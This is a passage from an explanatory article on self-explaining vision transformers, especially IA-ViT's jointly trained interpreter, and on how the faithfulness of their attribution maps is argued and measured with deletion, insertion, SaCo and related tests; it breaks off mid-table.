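# Self-explaining vision transformers and the faithfulness of their built-in explanations

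## Vision transformers and explanations built into them

A self-explaining vision transformer is a neural network that gives each image a class label and an explanation of that label. The explanation is usually a map laid over the image, bright where a region mattered to the classification and dark where it did not. Vision transformers are now used in medical diagnosis, remote sensing and industrial inspection. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on explaining them, gives a reason for wanting a map: a clinician has to know whether the model detected a lesion or an artefact of the scan before acting on its output.

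Researchers build the explanation into the model in the hope that the map will show what the classification depended on. How the network moves information between parts of the image largely determines whether it does.

### One image through a ViT-B/16

The transformer began as an architecture for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-B/16 model is the "Base" size, with 86 million learned parameters, and works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

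Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The model cuts it into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

patches, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image and $P$ is the side of a patch. A patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values each, so 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a new vector, which also happens to have 768 entries in this configuration. That vector is the patch's token. The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that differs from place to place in the grid, because nothing else in the token records where the patch came from.

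The model adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token corresponds to no patch and starts with the same value for every image. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block performs self-attention, in which tokens exchange information, and then runs a small two-layer network on each token separately. The model adds the output of each operation to its input, so tokens keep their earlier content and accumulate additions as they move through the blocks.

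The model predicts the class from the final class token alone. A linear head, a single matrix with one set of weights per class, turns the token's 768 numbers into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This step doesn't use the final versions of the 196 patch tokens, but they also contain a good deal of information about the class, so several built-in explainers use them to produce explanations.

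### Self-attention

Everything that passes from one patch to another passes through self-attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The query, key and value matrices have one row per token. Three sets of learned weights turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which in ViT-B/16 are vectors of $d_k = 64$ numbers each. The queries and keys determine how much each token's value contributes to the output.

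Suppose one patch shows part of a boat's hull. To update that patch's token, the model computes the dot product of the token's query with the key of each of the 197 tokens, including its own. A large product means a good match. The model divides each product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, because large products would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. The softmax then turns the 197 results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The update is the sum of all 197 values, each multiplied by its weight. If a patch of water has a weight of 0.3, its value makes up three tenths of the mixture.

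A single mixture of this kind blurs everything together, so each block computes 12 in parallel. Each of these computations is called an attention head and has its own learned parameters. The model joins the 12 outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The 12 blocks have 144 heads in total, each with 197 × 197 attention weights, which makes about 5.6 million attention weights for one photograph. Anyone who wants to use them as an explanation has to select some or average them.

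Every block of a vision transformer mixes information between patches, over any distance. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a unit in an early layer receives input only from a small neighbourhood. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information and found that some heads already draw on most of the image in the lowest layers. Other heads stay local at first, and the distances grow with depth. So the token that started as a piece of hull can contain information about the water after a single block. After twelve blocks, knowing which patch the token started from tells us rather little about what it contains. A score attached to that token is therefore not automatically a score for the pixels of the patch, which causes problems for several designs.

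### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every pixel or patch a score for its importance to a prediction. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) define it for a classifier $f$ that turns an image $\mathbf{I}$ into class probabilities. An attribution method $\Phi_f$ takes the image and one target class $t$, and returns a map $\mathbf{A} = \Phi_f(\mathbf{I}, t)$ in which the entry $a_{ij}$ reflects how important location $(i,j)$ was to the probability of $t$. For vision transformers, the method often yields only one score per patch, for example a 14 by 14 grid, so the map looks blocky when stretched over the image.

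Each map in this definition belongs to one image and one class, but the class is easy to overlook because people who demonstrate a method often show only the map for the correct class. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She also objects that even a correct map shows only where the relevant information is, not what the network did with it.

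The numbers in a map can also mean different things. They may only rank the patches, or they may be shares that add up to the model's score for the class, so that a patch with a score of 2 contributed 2 of the total. The coloured overlay looks the same in both cases. *HiLRP* argues that they should be shares, and points out that a map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest point and can still pass a test of whether that point falls on the object.

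Most attribution methods are post hoc, which means that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model is finished. Schinagl and colleagues sort these methods by how they compute their scores.

- Propagation methods trace gradients, activations or attention weights through the network. They are cheap, but they depend on the architecture and can favour low-level features such as edges.
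- Perturbation methods change parts of the image and record how the output changes. This measures the effect of the input directly, at the price of many runs of the model for one map.
- Learned explainers are second networks that someone trains to output maps for the first. They are fast once trained, but if their training targets came from another attribution method they may adopt its biases.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-explaining models as those that produce a prediction and its explanation in the same run, without a separate explanation procedure. These models are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". The labels cover very different constructions, and some labels imply stronger guarantees than others.

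### Why build the explainer in

One reason to build explanations into a model is to reduce computation. SHAP, a popular perturbation method, approximates Shapley values, which average a patch's effect on the output over all orders in which the patches could be added. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP typically needs hundreds of runs of the model per image. Grad-CAM, a propagation method, needs a backward pass to compute gradients in addition to the forward pass. A self-explaining model produces both the label and the map in one forward pass.

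That saves computation for anyone who explains many images, but it moves some of the work to training. Yoshikawa and colleagues note that training such a model requires either ready-made explanations to learn from or many extra forward computations. A learned post hoc explainer also produces its map in a single pass, and it leaves the original classifier unchanged. Speed alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to build the explainer into the classifier.

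The more important motive is the hope that the explanations will be faithful, which for now means that they reflect what the model actually did. Rudin makes the best-known argument for this. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model and nobody would need the black box. Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem, she says, because they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes.

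Her argument is about models with a constrained form, such as a short list of if-then rules on a person's age and number of past crimes. In a model like that, the explanation is the computation. A vision transformer with an explainer attached still has its 12 blocks and 86 million parameters, and it does not obviously inherit the guarantee that its explanation matches its computation. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) nonetheless claim faithful explanations for such a design in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*. They train an interpreter together with the predictor to simulate the predictor's behaviour. Ji and colleagues are more guarded about the general idea. They write that training a network with a separate structure for the contributions of its inputs does not guarantee meaningful attributions.

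### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Much of this debate relies on definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but nothing in the definitions is specific to text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that "reasoning process" has no agreed formal meaning, so a workable definition for image classifiers is that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the prediction depended on.

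Two classifiers can perform similarly while relying on different parts of an image. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small local features over the whole image. On photographs of boats, the deep network reached 77.20% average precision and the Fisher vector model 70.88%. Attribution maps placed most of the importance on the boat for the deep network, but on the water below it for the Fisher vector model. A later analysis, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), found that the Fisher vector model predicted boats from the presence of water in almost all samples of the dataset. This evidence comes from post hoc maps, so it is only as reliable as the method that produced them. Bach and colleagues tested that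 method by disturbing the highest-scoring regions with noise, and the class scores fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order.

If the classifier still recognises boats by the water but its map highlights the hull, its label for this photograph is still correct. The map is plausible, because a person would look for a boat at the hull, but it is unfaithful, and anyone who trusts it will expect the classifier to recognise a boat on a trailer. A map highlighting the water would have been faithful but would have looked like a mistake. Accuracy does not help distinguish these cases, since a prediction can be right for a bad reason, and a faithful map of a wrong prediction has to highlight whatever caused the error.

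Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasons. They also reject asking people to judge the quality of explanations, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. Even if users make better decisions with the explanations than without, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful. They imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would soon make better decisions with it because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any of them.

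Two more of their points apply directly to self-explaining models. First, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post hoc method before anyone relies on it. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. A perfectly faithful explanation of a large network probably does not exist, and counterexamples are so easy to find that a single one shows little. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

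### Three relations between explanation and prediction

What a built-in explanation can guarantee depends on how it connects to the prediction, and here the designs differ a great deal.

Some self-explaining vision transformers compute the explanation alongside the prediction. The model of Yoshikawa and colleagues applies the same linear head to every token, producing class scores from the class token and attributions from the patch tokens. The interpreter of Qiang and colleagues has more components of its own, but it also runs alongside the prediction. In both models, the prediction and explanation are trained together and share most of the network, but removing the explanation branch after training would not change any classification. The class token can therefore draw on the water in an image of a ship while the patches on the hull get the highest attributions.

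In others, the explanation adds up to the prediction. Ji and colleagues write the general form as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i(x)\, x_i + \phi_0$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of part $i$ of the input, $\alpha_i(x)$ is the coefficient that the model gives it for this particular input, and $\phi_0$ is a constant. The terms of the sum are the explanation. A bright hull then means that the hull's features really did raise the score for "boat" by that amount, although after twelve blocks of mixing those features may owe something to the water.

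Finally, the explanation can limit the predictor's input. In the same formula, exactly $K$ of the $\alpha_i$ are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the model picks $K$ parts of the input and classifies from those. If it picks the hull and removes the water before any mixing, the predictor receives only the hull's pixels.

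## How a jointly trained interpreter works

The Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer (IA-ViT) computes an explanation alongside its prediction. Qiang and colleagues, who first posted the paper in September 2023 and later revised it, claim that these explanations are faithful, and their claim is unusually explicit for this kind of model. IA-ViT has a feature extractor, a predictor and an interpreter, which are trained together.

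Qiang and colleagues report that the class token and the patch tokens in ordinary vision transformers give consistent predictions and attention maps. This observation led to the design because it suggests that a second classifier could use only the patch tokens, make nearly the same predictions as the first, and have a simpler structure that is easier to inspect.

### One image, two predictions

The extractor is the ViT-B/16 described above, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image goes through its 12 blocks and comes out as 197 tokens. The predictor computes class scores from the class token, as in a standard vision transformer. The interpreter passes the other 196 tokens through one more self-attention layer and then through its own classification head. The model therefore makes two predictions for each image, and the predictor's is used as the model's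 output.

The paper's method section describes a linear classification head, but its experimental section describes two fully connected layers. This matters somewhat for the explanation because two layers normally have a nonlinear step between them, which adds another transformation between the attention weights and the class scores.

The interpreter's self-attention layer has a single head, and its attention weights are the explanation. This avoids having to choose among the extractor's 144 heads or average them. A single head still produces 196 × 196 weights for an image, so making a map with one number per patch requires summarizing them, such as by averaging the weights each patch receives.

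The interpreter uses the final patch tokens, which the predictor does not use. The last block updates the class token and the patch tokens in parallel from the output of the eleventh block, so the final patch tokens cannot affect the class token. In a plain vision transformer, the classification loss does not depend on them, and in IA-ViT they matter only because the interpreter uses them. The two predictions share the first eleven blocks, and the last block applies the same learned weights to every token, but their final inputs are different vectors. Anything that makes the interpreter's explanation true of the predictor has to come from this shared computation and from the training losses.

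### Learning from the predictor's outputs

The predictor learns from the correct labels through the standard cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. The interpreter trains on the predictor's outputs instead of the labels, a technique called knowledge distillation.

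Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation, a technique for compressing a large network, or the averaged predictions of several networks, into one network small enough to run with little compute. The small network is trained to reproduce the large network's whole output distribution instead of just the correct label. The distribution contains more information than the label because it includes probabilities for all the wrong classes, which show how the large network generalises. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, the large network might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the probability of "carrot".

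The small probabilities are the informative part, but they are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the distribution by dividing the class scores by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$q_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{\exp(v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the score for class $i$. Suppose the scores for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 4 they are 77%, 17% and 6%, and a network that confuses trucks with carrots now pays a noticeable price.

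In IA-ViT the predictor is the teacher and the interpreter is the student. If $q^{(\tau)}$ is the predictor's softened distribution over $C$ classes and $p^{(\tau)}$ the interpreter's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kd} = -\tau^2 \sum_{i=1}^{C} q_i^{(\tau)} \log p_i^{(\tau)}$$

This is the standard form. Qiang and colleagues' printed formula divides the probabilities, rather than the scores, by $\tau$, but they describe a softened distribution, so they presumably mean the standard form.

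The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the loss from fading as the temperature rises. Without it, the gradient with respect to the interpreter's score $z_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_i^{(\tau)} - q_i^{(\tau)}\right) \approx \frac{1}{C\tau^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

where the approximation holds at high temperatures if both sets of scores average zero. The training signal shrinks with the square of the temperature, and multiplying by $\tau^2$ restores it. The right-hand side also shows that distillation at high temperature amounts to pulling the student's scores towards the teacher's, class by class.

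Distillation worked well in Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected one parameter, the bias for that class, the student network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

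Hinton and colleagues explain this success by treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the parameters that implement it. A student with a different architecture can therefore learn the teacher's mapping, but distillation does not constrain how the student computes it. If the predictor recognises boats by the water, an interpreter that recognises them by the hull can still have a very low distillation loss, as long as hulls and water appear together in the training photographs.

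### Aligning the attention weights

Qiang and colleagues add a loss computed directly on attention weights. In the last block of the extractor, the class token has an attention weight for every patch in each of the 12 heads. They average these over the heads to get one vector per image, $\alpha_{ext}$, and compare it with the corresponding vector from the interpreter, $\alpha_{int}$, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which comes from a statistical test of whether two samples were drawn from the same distribution.

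In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$\mathrm{MMD}[\mathcal{F},P,Q] = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)] \right)$$

A function $f$ turns every observation into a number, and the formula compares the average of that number under the two distributions. Some functions miss differences that others reveal. If two groups of people have the same average height but one group varies more, $f(x) = x$ gives equal averages, whereas $f(x) = x^2$ does not. The MMD is the largest gap between the two averages that any function in the class produces. The class has to be rich enough to reveal every difference between the distributions, but restricted enough that a sample of reasonable size gives a good estimate.

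Gretton and colleagues get such a class from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two observations are. The Gaussian kernel, which IA-ViT uses, equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a kernel, nobody has to search for the best function, because the answer has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

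where $x'$ and $y'$ are further independent draws from the same two distributions. In words, it is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across them. Take the samples $\{0,1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ with the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2)$. The similarity within each sample averages 0.684 and the similarity across them 0.439, so the squared MMD is about 0.49 and the MMD 0.70. If both samples were $\{0,1\}$, all the averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. For the underlying distributions, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when they are identical. It can even separate a Gaussian from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance.

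In IA-ViT, each observation is a whole vector of attention weights. Training uses batches of 64 images, so one sample contains 64 vectors from the interpreter and the other contains 64 from the extractor. The estimate averages over all pairs and ignores the order within each sample, so it gives no special weight to comparing the two vectors from the same image.

Qiang and colleagues also analyse the gradient of this loss. With a Gaussian kernel, an attention vector far from all the others contributes almost nothing, so the loss mainly draws typical vectors together. They conclude that the model learns from "high-density areas" and that its maps therefore concentrate on the target object. But the density in their analysis is that of attention vectors from different images, which is unrelated to where the object appears within any one image, so I would not read the analysis as support for the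 maps.

### What reaches the shared extractor

The full training objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ce} + (1-\beta)\,(\mathcal{L}_{kd} + \mathcal{L}_{reg})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is the MMD between the two sets of attention vectors and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Qiang and colleagues adjust $\beta$ and $\tau$ for each dataset, train for 200 epochs, and keep the version with the highest validation accuracy.

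All three losses can change the extractor. The cross-entropy loss acts on it through the class token, as in ordinary training. The distillation loss acts on it through the patch tokens, because the interpreter can match the predictor more easily if those tokens carry the right information. The MMD loss acts on it through the extractor's own attention weights and through the interpreter's, which the interpreter computes from the extractor's tokens.

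The distillation loss may also change the predictor. Hinton and colleagues distil from a teacher that has finished training, so only the student changes. IA-ViT's formula does not mark the predictor's output as fixed, and if gradients pass through that output, training can reduce the mismatch by changing either the predictor or the interpreter. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) uses the same approach to find faulty software modules and presents the effect on the predictor as an advantage, because the loss also pushes it towards discriminative features.

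The two parts can therefore agree because the interpreter has learned to imitate the predictor, or because the predictor has become easier to imitate. The second isn't necessarily bad, since a predictor that relies on evidence a simple interpreter can also use might be more interpretable. But an IA-ViT's explanations apply to that model, and someone who trains one should not use them to explain the plain vision transformer they would otherwise have deployed.

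A fairness experiment suggests that the predictor does change. The task is to predict celebrities' hair colour in the CelebA dataset, where a classifier can exploit the correlation between hair colour and gender. The gap in true positive rates between the genders was 12.95 for the plain model and 9.81 for IA-ViT. A second measure, which also includes false positives, fell from 8.69 to 5.76. Qiang and colleagues take this as evidence that their training extracts "real" features rather than spurious ones. The experiment covers only one dataset and one attribute, and it tests the classifications, not whether the maps would reveal the remaining reliance on gender.

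### The cost in accuracy

Qiang and colleagues compared IA-ViT with a plain ViT on four datasets. CIFAR10 and STL10 each have ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and the other two tasks, Dog&Cat and CelebA, have two classes each.

| All figures in % | CIFAR10 | STL10 | Dog&Cat | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plain ViT | 98.93 | 99.31 | 99.72 | 96.87 |
| Accuracy of IA-ViT's predictor | 97.51 | 97.73 | 98.82 | 96.16 |
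| Accuracy of IA-ViT's interpreter | 97.24 | 95.42 | 97.76 | 96.09 |
| Relative drop from the plain ViT to the predictor | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The drop in accuracy averages 1.16%, which Qiang and colleagues do not consider substantial. That is generous, since the plain models were already close to perfect. Mistakes rise from 107 to 249 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, and from 14 to 59, about four times as many, on the 5,000 images of Dog&Cat. The increase is modest only on CelebA, at a little under a quarter.

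The interpreter never trains on the labels, yet its accuracy is only 0.07 percentage points below the predictor's on CelebA and 2.31 points below on STL10, which has just 5,000 training images. Accuracy against the correct labels doesn't show whether the two agree on each image, however, because equally accurate classifiers can make mistakes on different images.

All four tasks are also easy by current standards. The two-class datasets have only one wrong class, so the soft targets contain only the predictor's confidence, without the similarities among wrong classes that make distillation so informative in the BMW example. A good result on these datasets gives limited reason to expect the same with a thousand classes.

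### Two designs from 2022

Before IA-ViT, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2022) built an explanation into a transformer called eX-ViT by changing the attention inside the extractor. They replaced the softmax with a scaling that limits the length of the attention weights. They argued that optimisation must then align the weights with informative parts of the input, and the same argument reappears in IA-ViT. A further module splits the extractor's features into several "attributes", which might correspond to colours, textures or body parts. One loss makes the attributes differ from each other, and another keeps them consistent between two altered copies of the same image.

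Yu and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful, but their main test was segmentation, or outlining objects. They used the maps as training labels for a segmentation model, which then reached an average overlap of 71.2% with the true outlines on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. The best earlier method in their comparison that also trained only on image-level labels reached 68.8%. The result is useful for segmentation, but it measures whether the maps cover the objects. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly on this test.

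The Concept Transformer has a quite different structure. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaced the classification head of an ordinary network with attention between the patches and a list of concepts that the user defines, such as the shape or colour of a bird's beak. The score for class $i$ is

$$s_i(x) = \sum_{c} \gamma_c(x)\,(\beta_c)_i$$

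where $\gamma_c(x)$ is the average attention that the patches of image $x$ give to concept $c$, and $(\beta_c)_i$ is a learned number for how much that concept supports class $i$. This number is the same for every image. The explanation consists of the values $\gamma_c(x)$, and the class scores depend on the image only through them.

Rigotti and colleagues can therefore prove that setting $\gamma_c(x)$ to zero always lowers the probability of the class that concept $c$ supports most. No one has proved this for IA-ViT. In one of their examples, the model classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, with the ten digits as concepts. It classifies an 8 as odd, and the concept scores show that it did so because the concept "9" received the highest attention.

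The guarantee covers only the last step, from the concept scores to the class. The concept scores come from patch tokens that a deep network has already mixed, so a high score for "beak" may not come from the beak. To make the concepts match their names, Rigotti and colleagues add a loss that pulls the attention towards human annotations of which patches contain which concept. They say they added this loss to make the explanations plausible; the linear sum is what makes them faithful.

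### The case for faithfulness

IA-ViT has no such sum, so the case for its explanations must rest on how the interpreter is trained and how well its maps perform. Qiang and colleagues argue from three premises that the interpreter "simulates the behavior of the predictor and provides a faithful explanation".

1. **The outputs match.** Distillation trains the interpreter to give a high probability to the class that the predictor chooses, which they say increases the fidelity of the explanations to the model's outputs.
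2. **The attention is aligned.** The MMD loss brings the interpreter's attention weights and the extractor's towards the same distribution.
3. **The maps score well.** On all four datasets they have better deletion and insertion scores than two post hoc methods applied to a plain ViT, and in the printed examples they concentrate on the object.

None of these premises is the same as the conclusion that the patches with high attention in the interpreter are the ones the predictor's output depended on. Even so, the argument appears in the literature largely unchanged. In their review of transformers' trustworthiness, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) present IA-ViT as an architectural solution to the limited faithfulness of post hoc methods. They write that its attention maps reveal which parts of the image most influenced the decision, citing the deletion and insertion scores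 as support.

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), an earlier paper on a similar design, was more cautious. It describes FLINT, in which an interpreter reads the predictor's hidden layers and trains together with it. The paper argues that this shared computation makes the interpreter highly faithful to the predictor but cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the two differ in their last part. It adds that anyone who cares most about faithfulness can use the interpreter as the final classifier.

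The same option exists for IA-ViT and, going by the figures above, would lower accuracy by between 0.07 and 2.31 percentage points. The interpreter would then no longer have to match a separate predictor, and the first two premises would be unnecessary. It would still be unclear whether the interpreter's attention weights show what its own output depended on.

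## How faithfulness is measured

The third premise in the case for IA-ViT is that its maps get good deletion and insertion scores. Researchers can't check a map against the truth because nobody knows which pixels a vision transformer actually relied on. Instead, they change the image or the model and see whether the result fits the map. If a map ranks the water as most important for "boat", covering the water should quickly lower the probability of "boat", and covering the lowest-ranked regions should make little difference.

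### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order from the highest-ranked on the map to the lowest, and records the probability of the class after each step. Removing a pixel means painting over it, usually with black or a blurred copy of the image. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 when 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are gone. The four strips under the curve are each 0.25 wide, and the height of each is the average of its two ends:

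$$0.25 \times (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.325$$

A worse map of the same image might rank the important pixels low, so that they are removed late and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. The area is then 0.6125. Real tests use many more steps and average the areas over many images.

An insertion test starts with the whole image painted over and restores the pixels, again highest-ranked first. A higher area is better. If both tests use the same paint, restoring only the highest-ranked quarter of the pixels produces the same image as painting over the lowest-ranked three quarters. A ranking's insertion score therefore equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score shows how much better a ranking does than its reverse. For random rankings, this difference is zero on average.

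Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that gives the hull 0.9 and the water 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The tests also remove pixels cumulatively. When an image contains redundant evidence, such as a hull and water that are each enough for "boat", the probability stays high until both are gone, and the score doesn't indicate which one the model used for the whole image.

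### AOPC, log-odds and SaCo

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, uses the same removal procedure but averages the drops from the starting probability:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(p_0 - p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the class after $k$ of $L$ steps. A higher value is better. The two maps above get 0.54 and 0.31. A model that is unsure from the start gets a low deletion score whatever the map, and AOPC removes that advantage. It replaces it with a handicap, since an unsure model has less probability to lose.

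The log-odds score averages $\log(p_k/p_0)$ over the images at a given level of removal, so more negative values are better. This common version compares probabilities rather than odds, despite its name. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 1.00 to 0.10, though the smaller fall would hardly change the area under a deletion curve. The score is therefore very sensitive to changes in small probabilities, which mostly occur when little of the image is left and the model's behaviour is hardest to interpret.

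None of these measures accounts for how much the scores within a map differ. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed one that does, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. SaCo sorts the pixels by score, splits them into groups of equal size, and removes each group separately from the full image. It then compares every pair of groups. If removing the higher-scoring group causes the larger drop in probability, SaCo adds the difference between the two groups' scores to a total, and otherwise subtracts it. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a number between −1 and 1.

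For example, three groups might have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each in turn might lower the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group correctly outranks the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second scores higher than the third but matters less, which subtracts their difference of 2. The coefficient is $(3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. SaCo gives little weight to a wrongly ordered pair with nearly equal scores, whereas deletion penalizes it as much as a confident error that has the same effect on the curve. SaCo assumes that the size of a score is meaningful, so it can be unfair to maps that only rank. It also removes one group at a time, so if two groups contain the same evidence, both can look unimportant.

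### Other tests

The model-randomisation test checks whether an explanation map depends on anything the model learned. The tester replaces trained weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it ignores the model, even though it produces neat outlines of objects. Passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the model learned.

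Qiang and colleagues report no randomisation test for IA-ViT, but the result of one such test follows from the architecture. The interpreter never uses the layers that turn the class token into the predictor's class scores, so randomising those layers in a trained IA-ViT would scramble its classifications but leave every map unchanged. The same is true of any map made only from attention weights in the extractor. The maps can still be useful, because the extractor does most of the model's computation, but they cannot reflect which features of the class token count towards which class.

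ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", keeps a model from making errors just because painted-over images look unlike its training data. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops much more than it does when random pixels are removed, the map found informative pixels.

But ROAR assumes that the new model needs the same evidence as the old one. If the old model recognises boats by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water. The new model, trained on images with the water removed, may learn to recognise hulls instead and be just as accurate, which would make the faithful map look useless. ROAR is better at measuring which pixels contain information about the class than which ones a particular model used. It also requires a full training run for each map and level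 of removal.

FunnyBirds avoids unfamiliar images in another way, by using computer-drawn birds whose classes differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The software can redraw a bird without its beak and fill the gap with normal background. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the model is not being tested on a new kind of image. The tester measures how much the class score falls when each part is removed and compares the drop with the importance the explanation gives that part. This is about as close as these tests get to checking an explanation against a known answer. However, the test works only for whole parts, and a method that does well on cartoon birds may not do well on photographs. According to *HiLRP*, benchmarks with such known answers are still narrow and mainly cover convolutional models.

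### Unfamiliar images

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on photographs with a third of their pixels painted black. If painting over those pixels lowers the probability of "boat", the model may have lost evidence for a boat, or the unfamiliar black region may have disrupted its prediction. A black shape can even act as evidence for another class. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves large shapes and colours visible, so a blurred patch of water can still raise the probability of "boat".

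As precautions, Qiang and colleagues run the tests once with black pixels and once with blurred ones and average the results. They also report the gap between the insertion and deletion scores, reasoning that relative differences are less affected by the unfamiliar images. The gap cancels any disturbance that affects both scores equally, but the disturbance may not be equal, since a compact black region and scattered black pixels may affect a model quite differently. Averaging the black-pixel and blurred-pixel results also hides any disagreement between them.

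Vision transformers accept any number of tokens, so patches can be removed by leaving out their tokens instead of replacing their pixels. This avoids the problem that replacement pixels can affect the class scores whatever the image originally showed. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) uses this method to compute explanation maps, but it works equally well for testing them. The reduced input is still unfamiliar to the model, and a model trained on 197 tokens may behave oddly with 60.

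Conversely, a model can be so robust to missing patches that removing them hardly affects it. *HiLRP* reports that modern vision transformers often keep their prediction when an important region is masked, and that scores based on such changes were then indistinguishable from noise. A bad score may then mean that the map is wrong, or that the model had the same evidence elsewhere in the image.

### One ranking on two models

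A second weakness of deletion scores, which matters more for IA-ViT, is that they depend on the model as well as the map. Scores of maps for two different models therefore aren't comparable, even when the images and the procedure are the same.

In this invented example, two classifiers rely on the same four quarters of an image in the same order of importance. A map that ranks the quarters in that order is correct for both, and the reversed map is as wrong as possible. The first classifier is robust and loses confidence slowly, while the second is sensitive and loses it quickly. Their probabilities are as follows.

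| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model, correct map | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.550 |
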